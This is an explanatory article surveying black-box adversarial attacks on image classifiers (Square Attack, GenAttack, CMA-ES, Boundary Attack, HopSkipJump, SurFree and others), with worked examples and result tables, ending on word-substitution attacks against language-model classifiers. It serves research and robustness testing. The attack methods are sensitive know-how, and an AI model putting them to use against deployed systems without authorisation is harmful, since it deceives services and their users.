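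Squares suit convolutional networks because the first layer slides small filters, for example 3 by 3 pixels, across the image and computes a weighted sum of the pixels under the filter at each position. A change affects that sum most if it covers the whole filter. If the attacker can change 36 pixels, a 6 by 6 square contains 16 complete 3 by 3 windows, a 4 by 9 rectangle contains 14, and a 2 by 18 strip contains none. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a square is the best shape for this purpose. Their argument covers only the first layer and the largest possible effect, but their experiments support it. They varied the proposed change in untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05.

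| Change proposed at each step | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels, each with its own sign | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels, one sign per colour | 339 | 53 |
| Square, each pixel with its own sign | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle, one sign per colour | 93 | 16 |
| Square, one sign per colour | 73 | 11 |

All five versions succeeded on every image. Starting from random noise instead of stripes raised the median query count in the last row from 11 to 26. On another network, VGG-16, the full attack had a median of one query, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half the images.

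Square Attack needs a different scheme under an L2 budget because all the pixels share the budget, so strengthening the change in one place means weakening it elsewhere. At each step, the attacker erases the perturbation in one square window and uses the freed budget to strengthen it in another. This version failed on 0.7% of images in the ResNet-50 test, compared with 12.7% for SimBA. Researchers now often run Square Attack as part of AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for testing defences.

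### Evolving a population

Random search tries to improve a single image, while evolutionary search keeps a population of images and uses them to produce new ones. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a general loop in which the attacker scores every candidate with a fitness function, selects parents that score well, varies or combines them to make offspring, and chooses which candidates survive into the next generation. The candidates can be anything the attacker knows how to vary, so the same loop also works on text and programs.

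The One Pixel attack is a small example. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, allowed themselves to change a single pixel by any amount, an L0 budget of one. A candidate is then just five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. The researchers used differential evolution with 400 candidates, as *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes. In its basic form, this method makes a new candidate from three existing ones, a, b and c, with the formula

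new = a + F · (b − c)

where F is a constant, often 0.5. The new candidate replaces its parent only if it scores better. At first the candidates are far apart, so the differences b − c are large and the search ranges widely. As the population gathers around good pixels, the differences shrink and the steps become smaller without any schedule.

Su and colleagues report that changing one pixel gave 68.36% of images in Kaggle's CIFAR-10 test set at least one wrong label, with an average confidence of 73.22%. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) lists success rates of only 22.60%, 35.20% and 31.40% for three networks on the original CIFAR-10 test set. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded on 16.04% of images against AlexNet, an early network, with an average confidence of 22.91% in the wrong label. The attack shows that some classifications are fragile, but its success rate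 depends heavily on the test set.

### One generation of GenAttack

*GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) is a targeted attack that uses a genetic algorithm to evolve perturbations of the whole image within an L-infinity budget. A candidate's fitness is the logarithm of the target class's probability minus the logarithm of the sum of all other classes' probabilities, so it rises as probability shifts to the target class.

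Suppose an attacker wants the model to label the grey four-pixel image from earlier "fox", and can change each pixel by at most 0.1. They start with four random perturbations and query the model with each. The probabilities here are invented.

| Candidate | Change to each pixel | Probability of "fox" | Fitness | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.08, −0.03, +0.05, −0.09 | 0.20 | −1.39 | 0.576 |
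| B | −0.06, −0.07, +0.02, +0.04 | 0.10 | −2.20 | 0.256 |
| C | +0.01, +0.09, −0.08, −0.02 | 0.05 | −2.94 | 0.121 |
| D | −0.04, +0.06, −0.01, +0.10 | 0.02 | −3.89 | 0.047 |

The last column is the softmax of the fitness values. Candidate A is the fittest, so it passes to the next generation unchanged. This rule, called elitism, ensures that the best score never gets worse. The attacker then draws two parents for each of the three remaining places.

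Suppose the first draw gives A and B. In crossover, the child takes each pixel at random from either parent, with odds that favour the fitter one. Here each pixel comes from A with probability 0.576 / (0.576 + 0.256) = 0.69. This example uses the selection chances because the paper's formula uses the raw fitness values, which are negative at this stage and would favour the weaker parent. Mutation adds random noise to a few pixels, and the attacker clips any change that exceeds the budget.

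| New candidate | Parents | After crossover | After mutation and clipping | Probability of "fox" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | | +0.08, −0.03, +0.05, −0.09 | 0.20 |
| E | A and B | +0.08, −0.07, +0.05, −0.09 | +0.08, −0.07, +0.10, −0.09 | 0.27 |
| F | A and C | +0.08, +0.09, +0.05, −0.09 | +0.08, +0.09, +0.05, −0.09 | 0.12 |
| G | A and A | +0.08, −0.03, +0.05, −0.09 | +0.08, −0.08, +0.05, −0.09 | 0.23 |

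Candidate E took its second pixel from B. Mutation then added 0.07 to its third pixel, which brought the change to 0.12, and clipping reduced that to 0.10. For G, the attacker drew A twice, which happens about a third of the time, so G differs from A only through mutation. E is now the fittest and will survive the next round.

Alzantot and colleagues used a population of only six, because each new member requires a query. For ImageNet, they also evolved a 96-by-96-pixel noise image and enlarged it, much as in ZOO, and reduced the amount of mutation whenever the best score stopped improving. Together, these two refinements cut the median number of queries from 97,493 to 11,081.

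The fitness function can also penalise large perturbations. In *POBA-GA* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2019), it combines this penalty with a reward for fooling the model, so the search looks for a small change instead of using all of a fixed perturbation budget. The population starts with varied kinds of noise to keep the candidates diverse. The paper also describes seeding the population with the results of white-box attacks, which a black-box attacker could obtain only from a surrogate.

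### GenAttack against ZOO

Alzantot and colleagues report that, in targeted attacks, GenAttack needed 2,126 times fewer queries than ZOO on MNIST, 2,568 times fewer on CIFAR-10 and 237 times fewer on ImageNet, although the ratio of the paper's ImageNet medians is 236.

| Data | GenAttack success | GenAttack median queries | ZOO success | ZOO median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 996 | 98% | 2,118,222 |
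| CIFAR-10 | 96.5% | 804 | 93.3% | 2,064,798 |
| ImageNet | 100% | 11,081 | 18% | 2,611,456 |

The comparison is uneven because ZOO minimises the L2 change with no L-infinity limit, whereas GenAttack works within an L-infinity budget. The researchers set this budget to match the average L-infinity change in ZOO's successful images, so GenAttack could change every pixel by the full amount without having to keep the total change small.

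GenAttack also stops as soon as it succeeds, whereas ZOO tries several values of the constant c, partly to find a smaller change after it has fooled the model. ZOO's settings allow 768,000 queries for each value, and its median query count on MNIST is nearly three times that, so the median run tried at least three values.

Other differences favoured ZOO. The medians include only successful attacks, so ZOO's ImageNet figure covers only the 18% of images on which it succeeded, probably the easier ones. GenAttack also had a limit of one million queries per ImageNet image, well below ZOO's median. GenAttack clearly needs far fewer queries, but the exact ratios between the medians are not very informative.

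Comparing GenAttack with the natural evolution strategies attack by Ilyas and colleagues is more informative, since both use an L-infinity budget of 0.05. Alzantot and colleagues give a median of 14,737 queries for the latter on Inception-v3, about a third more than GenAttack's 11,081. But Ilyas and colleagues reported a median of 11,550 on different images, close to GenAttack's. Most of the improvement over ZOO therefore doesn't depend on avoiding gradient estimates, because a better way of estimating them achieved nearly as much.

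### Learning which pixels to change together

GenAttack mutates each pixel independently, although changes to pixels often work best in combination. The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) learns these combinations during the search. The attacker draws candidates from a Gaussian distribution with a mean, an overall step size and a covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of variables tends to change together. After querying the model with these candidates, the attacker moves the mean towards the best ones and stretches the distribution in their directions.

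Suppose the three best of six candidates changed two pixels by (0.3, 0.2), (0.2, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.05). With equal weights, the mean moves by (0.2, 0.15). Since the successful changes raised both pixels, the matrix changes so that later candidates tend to raise or lower the two together. The step size grows if the mean keeps moving in one direction over several generations and shrinks if successive moves cancel out.

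CMA-ES needs only the ranking of the candidates, as *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) notes. This makes it less sensitive to noisy scores, which is one reason *You Only Query Once* (2021) uses it for an objective with high variance. Its drawback is the size of its covariance matrix, which has 3,072², or about 9.4 million, entries for a CIFAR-10 image and 72 billion for an Inception-v3 image. *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack* (2019) calls the method "catastrophically slow in high dimension" because each update requires the matrix's square root. The attacker can keep only the diagonal, which gives each variable its own step size but discards the correlations between variables. Alternatively, the attacker can reduce the number of variables with tiles, as in the bandit attack.

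The same paper also used the much simpler (1+1) evolution strategy, in which one parent produces one child at each step and the child replaces the parent if it scores better. The step size grows when more than about one child in five succeeds and shrinks when fewer do. This is random search with an adaptive step size, so the two families overlap.

### Choosing a corner of the budget

If the best perturbations are at the corners of the L-infinity budget, the attacker can simply choose whether to raise or lower each pixel value by ε. For a CIFAR-10 image, this leaves 2³⁰⁷² possibilities. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) treats the problem as choosing a set S of pixel values to raise, with all others lowered.

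The attacker adds blocks of pixels to a set S as long as each addition improves the objective, then removes blocks as long as each removal does, and alternates between the two until neither helps. The blocks are large at first, and the attacker divides them into smaller ones as the search goes on.

An objective is submodular if adding an element helps less as the set grows. For such an objective, this local search is guaranteed to reach at least a third of the best possible value. A neural network's loss isn't exactly submodular, so the paper proves a weaker bound that approaches one third as the loss gets closer to submodular.

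Andriushchenko and colleagues compared this attack with others on Inception-v3. All the attacks were untargeted and used 1,000 ImageNet images, an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. SignHunter searches for gradient signs by flipping one block at a time. The query figures are for successful attacks only.

| Attack | Failures | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
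| Bandit | 3.4% | 957 | 218 |
| Parsimonious | 1.5% | 722 | 237 |
| CMA-ES with tiles, continuous values | 0.8% | 630 | 259 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES with tiles, discrete values | 2.3% | 424 | 20 |
| SignHunter | 1.0% | 471 | 95 |
| Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |

Here the norms and query limits do match. The attacks that don't estimate a gradient did better than the bandit on most measures, and those that used only the corners needed fewer queries on average than all but one of the others. Square Attack can also place its squares anywhere, whereas Parsimonious and the tiled attacks use a fixed grid. However, the Parsimonious result comes from its own paper, and the table comes from the paper that introduced Square Attack.

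### Fitting a model to past queries

All these methods use a query's result to accept, reject or rank a candidate. Model-based methods also use the result to predict the loss at points they have not queried. BOBYQA, a general-purpose solver that Michael Powell published in 2009, fits a simple function to the objective values from earlier queries. It finds that function's best point within a trust region, the neighbourhood where the function is assumed to be reliable, and queries the true objective there. It then updates the function and the region, and repeats.

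The number of variables is again a problem, because a full quadratic function of 3,072 variables has about 4.7 million coefficients. BOBYQA fits its quadratic to fewer points than that, but Royer notes that people typically use it for problems with no more than a few hundred variables. *A Model-Based Derivative-Free Approach to Black-Box Adversarial Examples* (2020) therefore optimises small batches of variables in turn. For ImageNet it also increases the resolution in stages, as ZOO does. *An Empirical Study of Derivative-Free-Optimization Algorithms for Targeted Black-Box Attacks* (2020) calls this technique hierarchical lifting.

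For a batch of 50 variables, the attacker fits a linear function to 51 points and then has five more queries to improve on it. The earlier function f = x₁² + 3x₂ equals 7 at the point (1, 2), 7.21 after a step of 0.1 in x₁ alone, and 7.3 after a step of 0.1 in x₂ alone. The linear function through these three values is 7 + 2.1s₁ + 3s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the changes in x₁ and x₂. Its coefficients, 2.1 and 3, are the forward differences. In this simplified form, BOBYQA therefore begins with a gradient estimate for the batch and differs from the methods in the previous section only in its later updates.

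### Direct search and its limits

Direct search is an older family that includes SimBA-like methods. At each step, the attacker tries a set of directions at the current step size. If one improves the objective by more than a fixed threshold, they take that step and double the step size. If none does, they stay put and halve it. The directions must cover the space well enough that at least one points partly uphill, whichever way the gradient points. With n variables, this takes at least n + 1 directions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 variables, so an attacker may need 3,073 queries to find that the step is too long.

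Royer is among the researchers trying to make direct search practical for attacks. In a March 2026 talk, he explains that the best known bound on the number of queries for smooth functions grows with n², where n is the number of input dimensions. Trying a random direction and its opposite reduces this to n, a factor of about 3,000 for CIFAR-10. The bound still depends on n, and Royer concludes that random directions alone are not enough for adversarial attacks.

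His group therefore also restricts the perturbation to low rank. Other researchers had noticed that PGD tends to produce perturbations of approximately low rank, which are close to a product of two thin matrices. A 32 by 32 matrix has 1,024 entries, but one of rank 3 is the product of a 32 by 3 matrix and a 3 by 32 matrix, so the attacker can search over their 192 entries instead.

Royer tested this on 75 CIFAR-10 images with up to 30,720 queries each, counting a problem as solved when the loss reached a set value. Trying a full set of directions worked well at rank 3, but the random versions scaled better at higher ranks. The best methods solved only around half of the problems. These are early results for a theoretically well-founded method, and Royer did not compare it with Square Attack in this test.

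### Bayesian optimisation

When queries are very scarce, it can be worth doing a lot of computation to choose each one. Bayesian optimisation does this with a Gaussian process, a model that gives both a prediction and an uncertainty for the loss at every possible image. A kernel function k(x, x′) states how closely the losses at two images are likely to agree, usually much more closely when the images are near each other. After T queries, the prediction and its variance at a new image x are

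μ(x) = kᵀK⁻¹y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀK⁻¹k

Here y is the list of observed losses, k is the list of kernel values between x and the images already tried, and K is the table of kernel values among those images.

The attacker then picks the image that maximises an acquisition function. A common choice is the upper confidence bound, μ(x) + βσ(x), which favours images with a high predicted score or high uncertainty, and β sets the weight given to uncertainty. The attacker queries that image, adds the result to the data, and repeats.

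For example, take a single variable with the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2), one observed loss of 1 at x = 0, and β = 1.

| x | Prediction | Uncertainty (σ) | Upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

Of the three points, 1 is the best choice because it's close enough to the good result at 0 to be promising, but its loss is still uncertain. The attacker would learn nothing by repeating the query at 0, and the result there gives almost no information about the loss at 3.

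This reasoning fails in high dimensions because random points are nearly all about the same distance apart. Two random corners of an L-infinity budget of 0.05 on a CIFAR-10 image differ in about half of the 3,072 values, by 0.1 each, so they are about 3.9 apart in L2 distance, and nearly every pair is between 3.8 and 4.0 apart. The Gaussian process can therefore barely distinguish between untested corners, unless they are very close to one already tried. Maximising the acquisition function also becomes a hard search problem, and the time needed to invert K grows with the cube of the number of queries.

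Researchers first used Bayesian optimisation against spam filters in 2017 and then against image classifiers. Andriushchenko and colleagues found it competitive only when the attacker can make only a few queries, and Square Attack did better even within the first 200 queries.

Cheng, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior*, address the problem with a surrogate model. The Gaussian process normally predicts a loss of zero wherever it has no data. They make it predict the surrogate's loss, f′(x), instead, so the formula for the prediction becomes

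μ(x) = f′(x) + kᵀK⁻¹(y − y′)

where y′ lists the surrogate's losses at the images already tried. The queries now only have to correct the surrogate's errors. Before any query, the uncertainty is the same everywhere under a standard kernel, so the first choice is simply the image that most fools the surrogate. The method therefore begins as a transfer attack and uses the target's answers to repair it. Earlier methods that used a surrogate's gradient as a prior had information only about the area around the current image, whereas this one uses the surrogate's loss over the whole budget.

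A poor surrogate can make the search worse than using no surrogate. Cheng and colleagues prove a bound on the regret, the gap between the best possible loss and the losses the attacker obtains. The bound is proportional to ‖f − f′‖, the distance between the target's loss function f and the surrogate's loss function f′, whereas the bound for ordinary Bayesian optimisation is proportional to ‖f‖. If f and f′ have equal norms, the surrogate improves the bound only when the cosine between them is above 0.5. Two unrelated functions in high dimensions are almost at right angles, and ‖f − f′‖ is then about 1.4 times ‖f‖.

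The method therefore multiplies f′ by a coefficient λ. The best λ is the inner product of f and f′ divided by ‖f′‖². This value is near zero if the surrogate f′ is unrelated to f, and the method then becomes ordinary Bayesian optimisation. When the cosine between f and f′ is 0.8, the best λ reduces the bound's leading factor to 0.6 of its usual value. The attacker can't calculate this λ exactly without knowing f, so the method adjusts it as results come in.

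Cheng and colleagues report a 100% success rate on CIFAR-10 with fewer than 20 queries on average. Square Attack and GenAttack need far more queries but no surrogate model, so the figures apply to attackers with different resources. The method is most useful to someone who already has a model similar to the target and whose transfer attacks narrowly fail.

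## How does an attack work when the model returns only a label?

With only labels, the loss that score-based attacks optimise becomes a step function. A small change, such as darkening one pixel of the cat photograph, shifts the scores slightly but leaves the label unchanged. Nearly every finite difference is therefore zero, and a random search or genetic algorithm cannot rank its candidates.

An attacker can rebuild a rough score by adding random noise to many copies of an image and counting how many of them get the target label. The label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues did this, which is why it typically needed millions of queries. Most label-only attacks avoid scores altogether. The attacker starts from an image that the model already mislabels and moves it towards the original while keeping the label wrong:

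minimise ‖x′ − x‖ over x′, subject to φ(x′) = 1

Here x is the original image, and φ(x′) is 1 if the model mislabels x′ and −1 if it doesn't. The attacker can calculate the distance without any queries, so they need the model only for φ. A starting image is easy to find. For an untargeted attack, attackers usually mix random noise into the original until the label changes. For a targeted attack, they can start with any image the model assigns to the target class.

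### Binary search for the boundary

The decision boundary is the set of points where the label changes. The straight line from the original to the starting image must cross it, and binary search finds a crossing. Suppose the model labels the original "cat" and the starting image "fox", and the label changes when a blend of the two is 30% starting image. The attacker doesn't know this figure, so they keep testing the midpoint of the interval that must contain it.

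| Query | Share of starting image | Label | Boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | fox | 0 and 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | cat | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | fox | 0.25 and 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.313 | fox | 0.25 and 0.313 |
| 5 | 0.281 | cat | 0.281 and 0.313 |
| 6 | 0.297 | cat | 0.297 and 0.313 |
| 7 | 0.305 | fox | 0.297 and 0.305 |

Each query halves the interval, so its width after n queries is 1/2ⁿ. Seven queries locate the boundary to within one percentage point, and twenty to within one part in a million. Stepping down from 100% one percentage point at a time would take about 70 queries. The attacker keeps the upper end of the interval, because the model still labels that image "fox". If the line crosses the boundary several times, the search finds only one crossing, which may not be the closest to the original.

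### Boundary Attack

Even the closest crossing on that line may be far from the closest point on the whole boundary. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, look for closer points with a random walk that they call Boundary Attack. The attacker repeats these steps:

1. Take a small step in a random direction, adjusted so that the distance to the original stays the same.
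2. Query the new image, and discard it if the label is correct again.
3. Otherwise take a small step towards the original, query again, and keep the result if the label is still wrong.

The attacker adjusts both step lengths as the results come in. A smooth boundary looks almost flat up close, so about half of the short sideways steps from a point on it should keep the wrong label. The attacker shortens these steps if far fewer do and lengthens them if half or more do. The attacker also shortens the step towards the original when it fails too often. The search ends when that step is close to zero, because the image can then get no closer to the original without regaining its correct label.

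On ResNet-50, Boundary Attack's median squared change to the image was less than half that of Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, and a third larger than that of DeepFool, another white-box attack. But it used an average of 1.2 million queries per image, whereas DeepFool needed about 7 forward and 37 backward passes. At the 1,800 requests per minute that Google's image service allowed in 2019, that many queries would take 11 hours. Much of the visible improvement comes early, though. In one targeted example that began with a photograph of a Dalmatian, the picture clearly showed a cat after about 10,000 queries, and the model still labelled it a Dalmatian.

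Brendel and colleagues also attacked two Clarifai services that recognise brands and celebrities, using only the top name each returned. For a few images the changes were as small as on ImageNet, but for most the mean squared change was at least 10,000 times larger, which left slightly noticeable noise in some pictures.

Because Boundary Attack uses only labels, it also works on models whose scores give an attacker little guidance. Defensive distillation, for example, pushes a network's probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradients of its loss vanish. A simple gradient attack failed completely on distilled networks, but Boundary Attack still succeeded, with changes about 8% larger than on the ordinary network for MNIST and about 50% larger for CIFAR-10.

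### HopSkipJump

Boundary Attack discards every step that restores the correct label, although each failure shows which side of the boundary a point is on. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses both failures and successes to estimate the boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to it. Each round of the attack has three stages.

In the first stage, a binary search brings the image to the boundary. In the second, the attacker makes B short probes of length δ in random directions u and combines the answers:

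ĝ = (1/B) · Σ φ(x′ + δuᵢ) · uᵢ

This is the random-direction estimator with each slope replaced by its sign. For example, suppose a toy model with two inputs returns "fox" when the second input is at least 3 and "cat" otherwise, so the normal to the boundary is (0, 1). From a point on the boundary, probes along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) return "fox", and one along (0.28, −0.96) returns "cat". Adding the first two directions and subtracting the third gives (−0.48, 2.36), which is within 12 degrees of the normal.

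Using signs instead of slopes loses little accuracy. In d dimensions, the estimate from B signs has a cosine of about √(2B/πd) with the normal, or 80% of what B exact slopes would give. The signs are this informative only very close to the boundary. A random probe of length δ moves towards or away from the boundary by only about δ/√d, so if the image is further from it than that, nearly every probe returns the same label. Chen and colleagues set δ to the distance from the original divided by d. The binary search must therefore end with the image no further from the boundary than about d^(−3/2) times that distance, which takes 26 queries for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. They also subtract the average sign from each sign before combining them, which reduces the noise when the image is slightly to one side of the boundary. ZoAR uses a similar baseline.

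In the third stage, the attacker steps along the estimated normal, deeper into the region of wrong labels. In round t, the step length starts at the current distance from the original divided by √t, and the attacker halves it until the new image gets a wrong label. The step usually takes the image further from the original, but the next binary search brings it closer than it was before the step. Suppose the original in the toy model is (0, 0) and the current image is (4, 3), at a distance of 5. A step of 5 along the true normal leads to (4, 8), and the line from there to the original crosses the boundary at (1.5, 3), which is 3.35 from the original. The next two rounds reduce the distance to 3.11 and 3.05, and the smallest possible distance is 3.

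The first round takes about 130 queries, 100 of which are probes. The number of probes in round t grows with √t, so 25,000 queries are enough for about 50 rounds. Two attacks from 2020, GeoDA and QEBA, follow the same plan but estimate the normal only among low-frequency patterns, which leaves fewer variables. GeoDA treats the boundary as a flat surface and, in its usual settings, uses about 40% more queries for each estimate than for the one before.

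All these attacks depend on the model returning the same label each time for the same input. If a model with some randomness had answered "cat" to the first query in the table above, the binary search would never have tested a value below 0.5. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts HopSkipJump to such models.

### Making the distance the objective

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack*, turned the problem back into one with a continuous objective. Their attack, called Opt, searches over directions θ from the original instead of over images. The objective is the distance to the boundary in each direction:

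g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which the model mislabels x + λθ/‖θ‖

In the toy model, g is 5 in the direction (4, 3) and 3.75 in the direction (3, 4). The label is still a step function, but g changes gradually as the direction turns if the boundary is smooth. It can jump if a small turn makes the line miss a small region of wrong labels. Where g changes gradually, the attacker can estimate its gradient from random directions, as in a score-based attack, and turn θ to reduce g.

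Each estimate takes many queries because every value of g requires a binary search. An estimate from 20 directions needs 21 values, or about 210 queries if each search takes ten. The searches also have to be precise, because the estimate depends on small differences between the distances in neighbouring directions.

Sign-OPT, by Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), needs only one query per direction because it measures only the sign of each difference, which, as with HopSkipJump, is nearly as useful as the slope. The attacker moves the current distance in a new direction and checks the label. In the toy model, the current direction (4, 3) has a distance of 5, and the point 5 away in the direction (3, 4) is (3, 4) itself. The model labels that point "fox", so the boundary must be closer in that direction. The attacker doesn't need to find the exact distance, which is 3.75. Twenty directions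 take 20 queries, plus one new search after each update.

RayS, by Chen and Gu (2020), measures distance by the L-infinity norm and doesn't estimate a gradient. The attacker considers only directions in which every entry is +1 or −1, which point to the corners of the L-infinity ball. As in SignHunter, they flip the signs of whole blocks of entries, starting with large blocks. To test a flip, they query the model once at the shortest distance found so far. If the label is still correct, they reject the flip; otherwise, they run a binary search to find the new, shorter distance. Most flips fail, so most need only one query.

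*ADBA* (2024) compares two new directions by testing both at the same trial distance. If only one of them changes the label, the boundary is closer in that direction. The method uses the median of typical boundary distances as the trial distance. If a random direction changes the label with probability p, exactly one of two independent directions does so with probability 2p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half, as it roughly is at the median distance.

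### SurFree

HopSkipJump uses most of its queries to estimate the normal to the decision boundary, and these queries don't bring the adversarial image any closer to the original. *SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2020) skips this estimate and uses its queries to try more directions.

At each step, the attacker picks a random direction perpendicular to the line between the original and the current image, and searches only in the plane containing that line and direction. If the boundary is flat, it cuts this plane in a straight line through the current image. The point on the boundary line closest to the original is the foot of a perpendicular from the original, so by Thales' theorem it lies on the circle whose diameter runs from the original to the current image. The attacker doesn't know the boundary line's slope, but this holds for any slope, so they only have to search along the circle,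 where one angle specifies each point.

The attack first tests angles of 30, −30, 20, −20, 10 and −10 degrees, and stops at the first one that keeps the label wrong. It then refines that angle with a binary search of at most ten queries. If all six angles fail, it drops the direction and starts the next one with slightly smaller angles. Each direction uses at most 16 queries, compared with about 130 for HopSkipJump's first round.

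In the toy model, the first test, at 30 degrees in the right direction, reduces the distance from 5 to 4.33. Refining the angle reduces it to 3.83. The best angle is 53 degrees, which gives (0, 3). With a real image, a random direction usually allows only a small angle and a small gain, so the choice of directions matters. On ImageNet, the mean distance after 1,000 queries was 17.2 with random pixel changes. It was 10.2 when Maho and colleagues used low-frequency patterns within 8-by-8-pixel blocks, scaled to resemble the photograph's content.

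These ideas have been traced to research on digital watermarks, which are hidden marks in images. From 1997, researchers in that field studied how to remove a mark by repeatedly querying its detector, and already used binary search and gradient estimates at the boundary. One of their methods, from 2007, used random directions and inspired SurFree.

### Evolution along the boundary

*EvolBA* (Tajima and Ono, 2024) uses the diagonal version of CMA-ES to choose the direction of each step along the boundary. (Dong and colleagues spell the name EvoIBA.) In each generation, the attacker queries 117 random variations of the current image, then adds the changes that keep the wrong label and subtracts those that don't, weighting each change by its candidate's rank. This is close to how HopSkipJump estimates the normal, but EvolBA adds the weights and adapts the spread of each variable between generations.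 The step along the boundary and the 26-query binary search are much the same as in HopSkipJump.

Tajima and Ono ran untargeted attacks on 50 ImageNet images and report the mean L2 distance after a given number of queries.

| Model | Attack | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 30,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Boundary Attack | 65.50 | 11.05 | 4.28 |
| ResNet-50 | HopSkipJump | 19.21 | 5.82 | 3.07 |
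| ResNet-50 | EvolBA | 23.88 | 6.78 | 3.52 |
| Inception-v3 | Boundary Attack | 75.70 | 8.62 | 2.05 |
| Inception-v3 | HopSkipJump | 50.32 | 41.15 | 31.48 |
| Inception-v3 | EvolBA | 21.54 | 3.70 | 1.85 |

On two other networks, HopSkipJump did better at 10,000 queries and EvolBA did slightly better at 30,000. The large gap on Inception-v3 is hard to interpret because HopSkipJump did far worse there than even Boundary Attack. HopSkipJump may have become stuck on some images, or its settings may not have suited the model.

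The researchers also tried a better starting image, made by replacing the fine detail of the original with that of a fractal. On Inception-v3, this cut the distance after 2,000 queries from 21.54 to 12.15, but by 30,000 queries the advantage had disappeared.

SparseEvo, from 2022, minimises the number of altered pixels. It evolves a mask with a 0 or 1 for each pixel, which determines whether the pixel comes from the original or from the starting image. The fittest masks take the fewest pixels from the starting image while keeping the label wrong. A straight-line search between the two images wouldn't work, because blending even a little of the starting image into the original changes nearly every pixel.

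### Distance, queries and success

A label-only attack starts from an image that already gets a wrong label, so without a limit on distance its success rate would be 100% before the search began. The informative measure is how close the image gets to the original within a given number of queries. Chen and colleagues report the median L2 distance for 100 ImageNet images on a ResNet-50.

| Attack | Goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
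|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | Untargeted | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| Opt | Untargeted | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| HopSkipJump | Untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Boundary Attack | Targeted | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| Opt | Targeted | 84.38 | 71.83 | 53.78 |
| HopSkipJump | Targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

On images of this size, a distance of 9.75 means that each pixel value typically changes by about 6 brightness levels out of 255, and 0.84 means a change of about half a level. Opt was ahead of Boundary Attack at 5,000 queries but behind it at 20,000, so a comparison at a single number of queries can be misleading. Targeted attacks remained much further from the original. Chen and colleagues suggest that a search that starts from an arbitrary picture of the target class may get stuck in a poor local minimum.

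Distances from different papers are also hard to compare. HopSkipJump's median distance was 0.84 after 20,000 queries, while Tajima and Ono reported a mean of 3.80 for the same type of network and number of queries. The tests used different images, and a few difficult images can greatly raise the mean while barely affecting the median.

To give a meaningful success rate, researchers have to state both a maximum distance and a maximum number of queries. Maho and colleagues did this for untargeted attacks on a ResNet-18, using 350 ImageNet images and the same starting image for every attack.

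| Attack | Within 30, 500 queries | Within 10, 500 queries | Within 5, 500 queries | Within 5, 2,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 56% | 13% | 7% | 13% |
| GeoDA | 79% | 25% | 14% | 39% |
| QEBA | 71% | 32% | 17% | 47% |
| SurFree | 90% | 44% | 23% | 50% |

GeoDA beats QEBA when the distance limit for success is 30 but loses to it when the limit is 10. HopSkipJump was also at a disadvantage because it searched over all the pixels, while the other three used low frequencies. SurFree's lead depends on the query budget too. After 10,000 queries QEBA had overtaken it, with a mean distance of 2.09 compared with 2.72 for SurFree, 3.48 for HopSkipJump and 4.63 for GeoDA.

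According to the survey *Back in Black*, SurFree created an adversarial example within 500 queries for 90% of test images when a typical change of 20 brightness levels was allowed, but for only 23% when the limit was about 3.

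## How does the search change when the input is text, a graph or a program?

An attacker who targets text, graphs or programs has to choose from a finite set of discrete edits, such as replacing a word or removing a link, because these inputs don't allow the tiny changes that work on pixels. Many of those edits would leave a sentence that makes no sense or a program that doesn't run.

### Why an embedding gradient does not name a word

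A language model first looks up each token (a word or part of a word) in a fixed table and replaces it with a list of numbers called an embedding. An attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to those numbers, which gives a direction in which to move the embedding. But the new position almost never matches an entry in the table, so it doesn't correspond to any token.

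The attacker can instead use the gradient to estimate the effect of each real word. If e is the embedding of the current word, e′ that of a replacement and g the gradient, the loss should change by about (e′ − e) · g. Suppose a sentiment classifier correctly labels a review containing the word "good" as positive. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the embedding of "good" is (1, 1) and the gradient there is (−2, 0).

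| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| decent | (0.6, 1.1) | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| solid | (0.75, 1.3) | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| poor | (−1, 0.8) | +4.0 | +2.9 |
| table | (−1.5, −2) | +5.0 | +0.1 |

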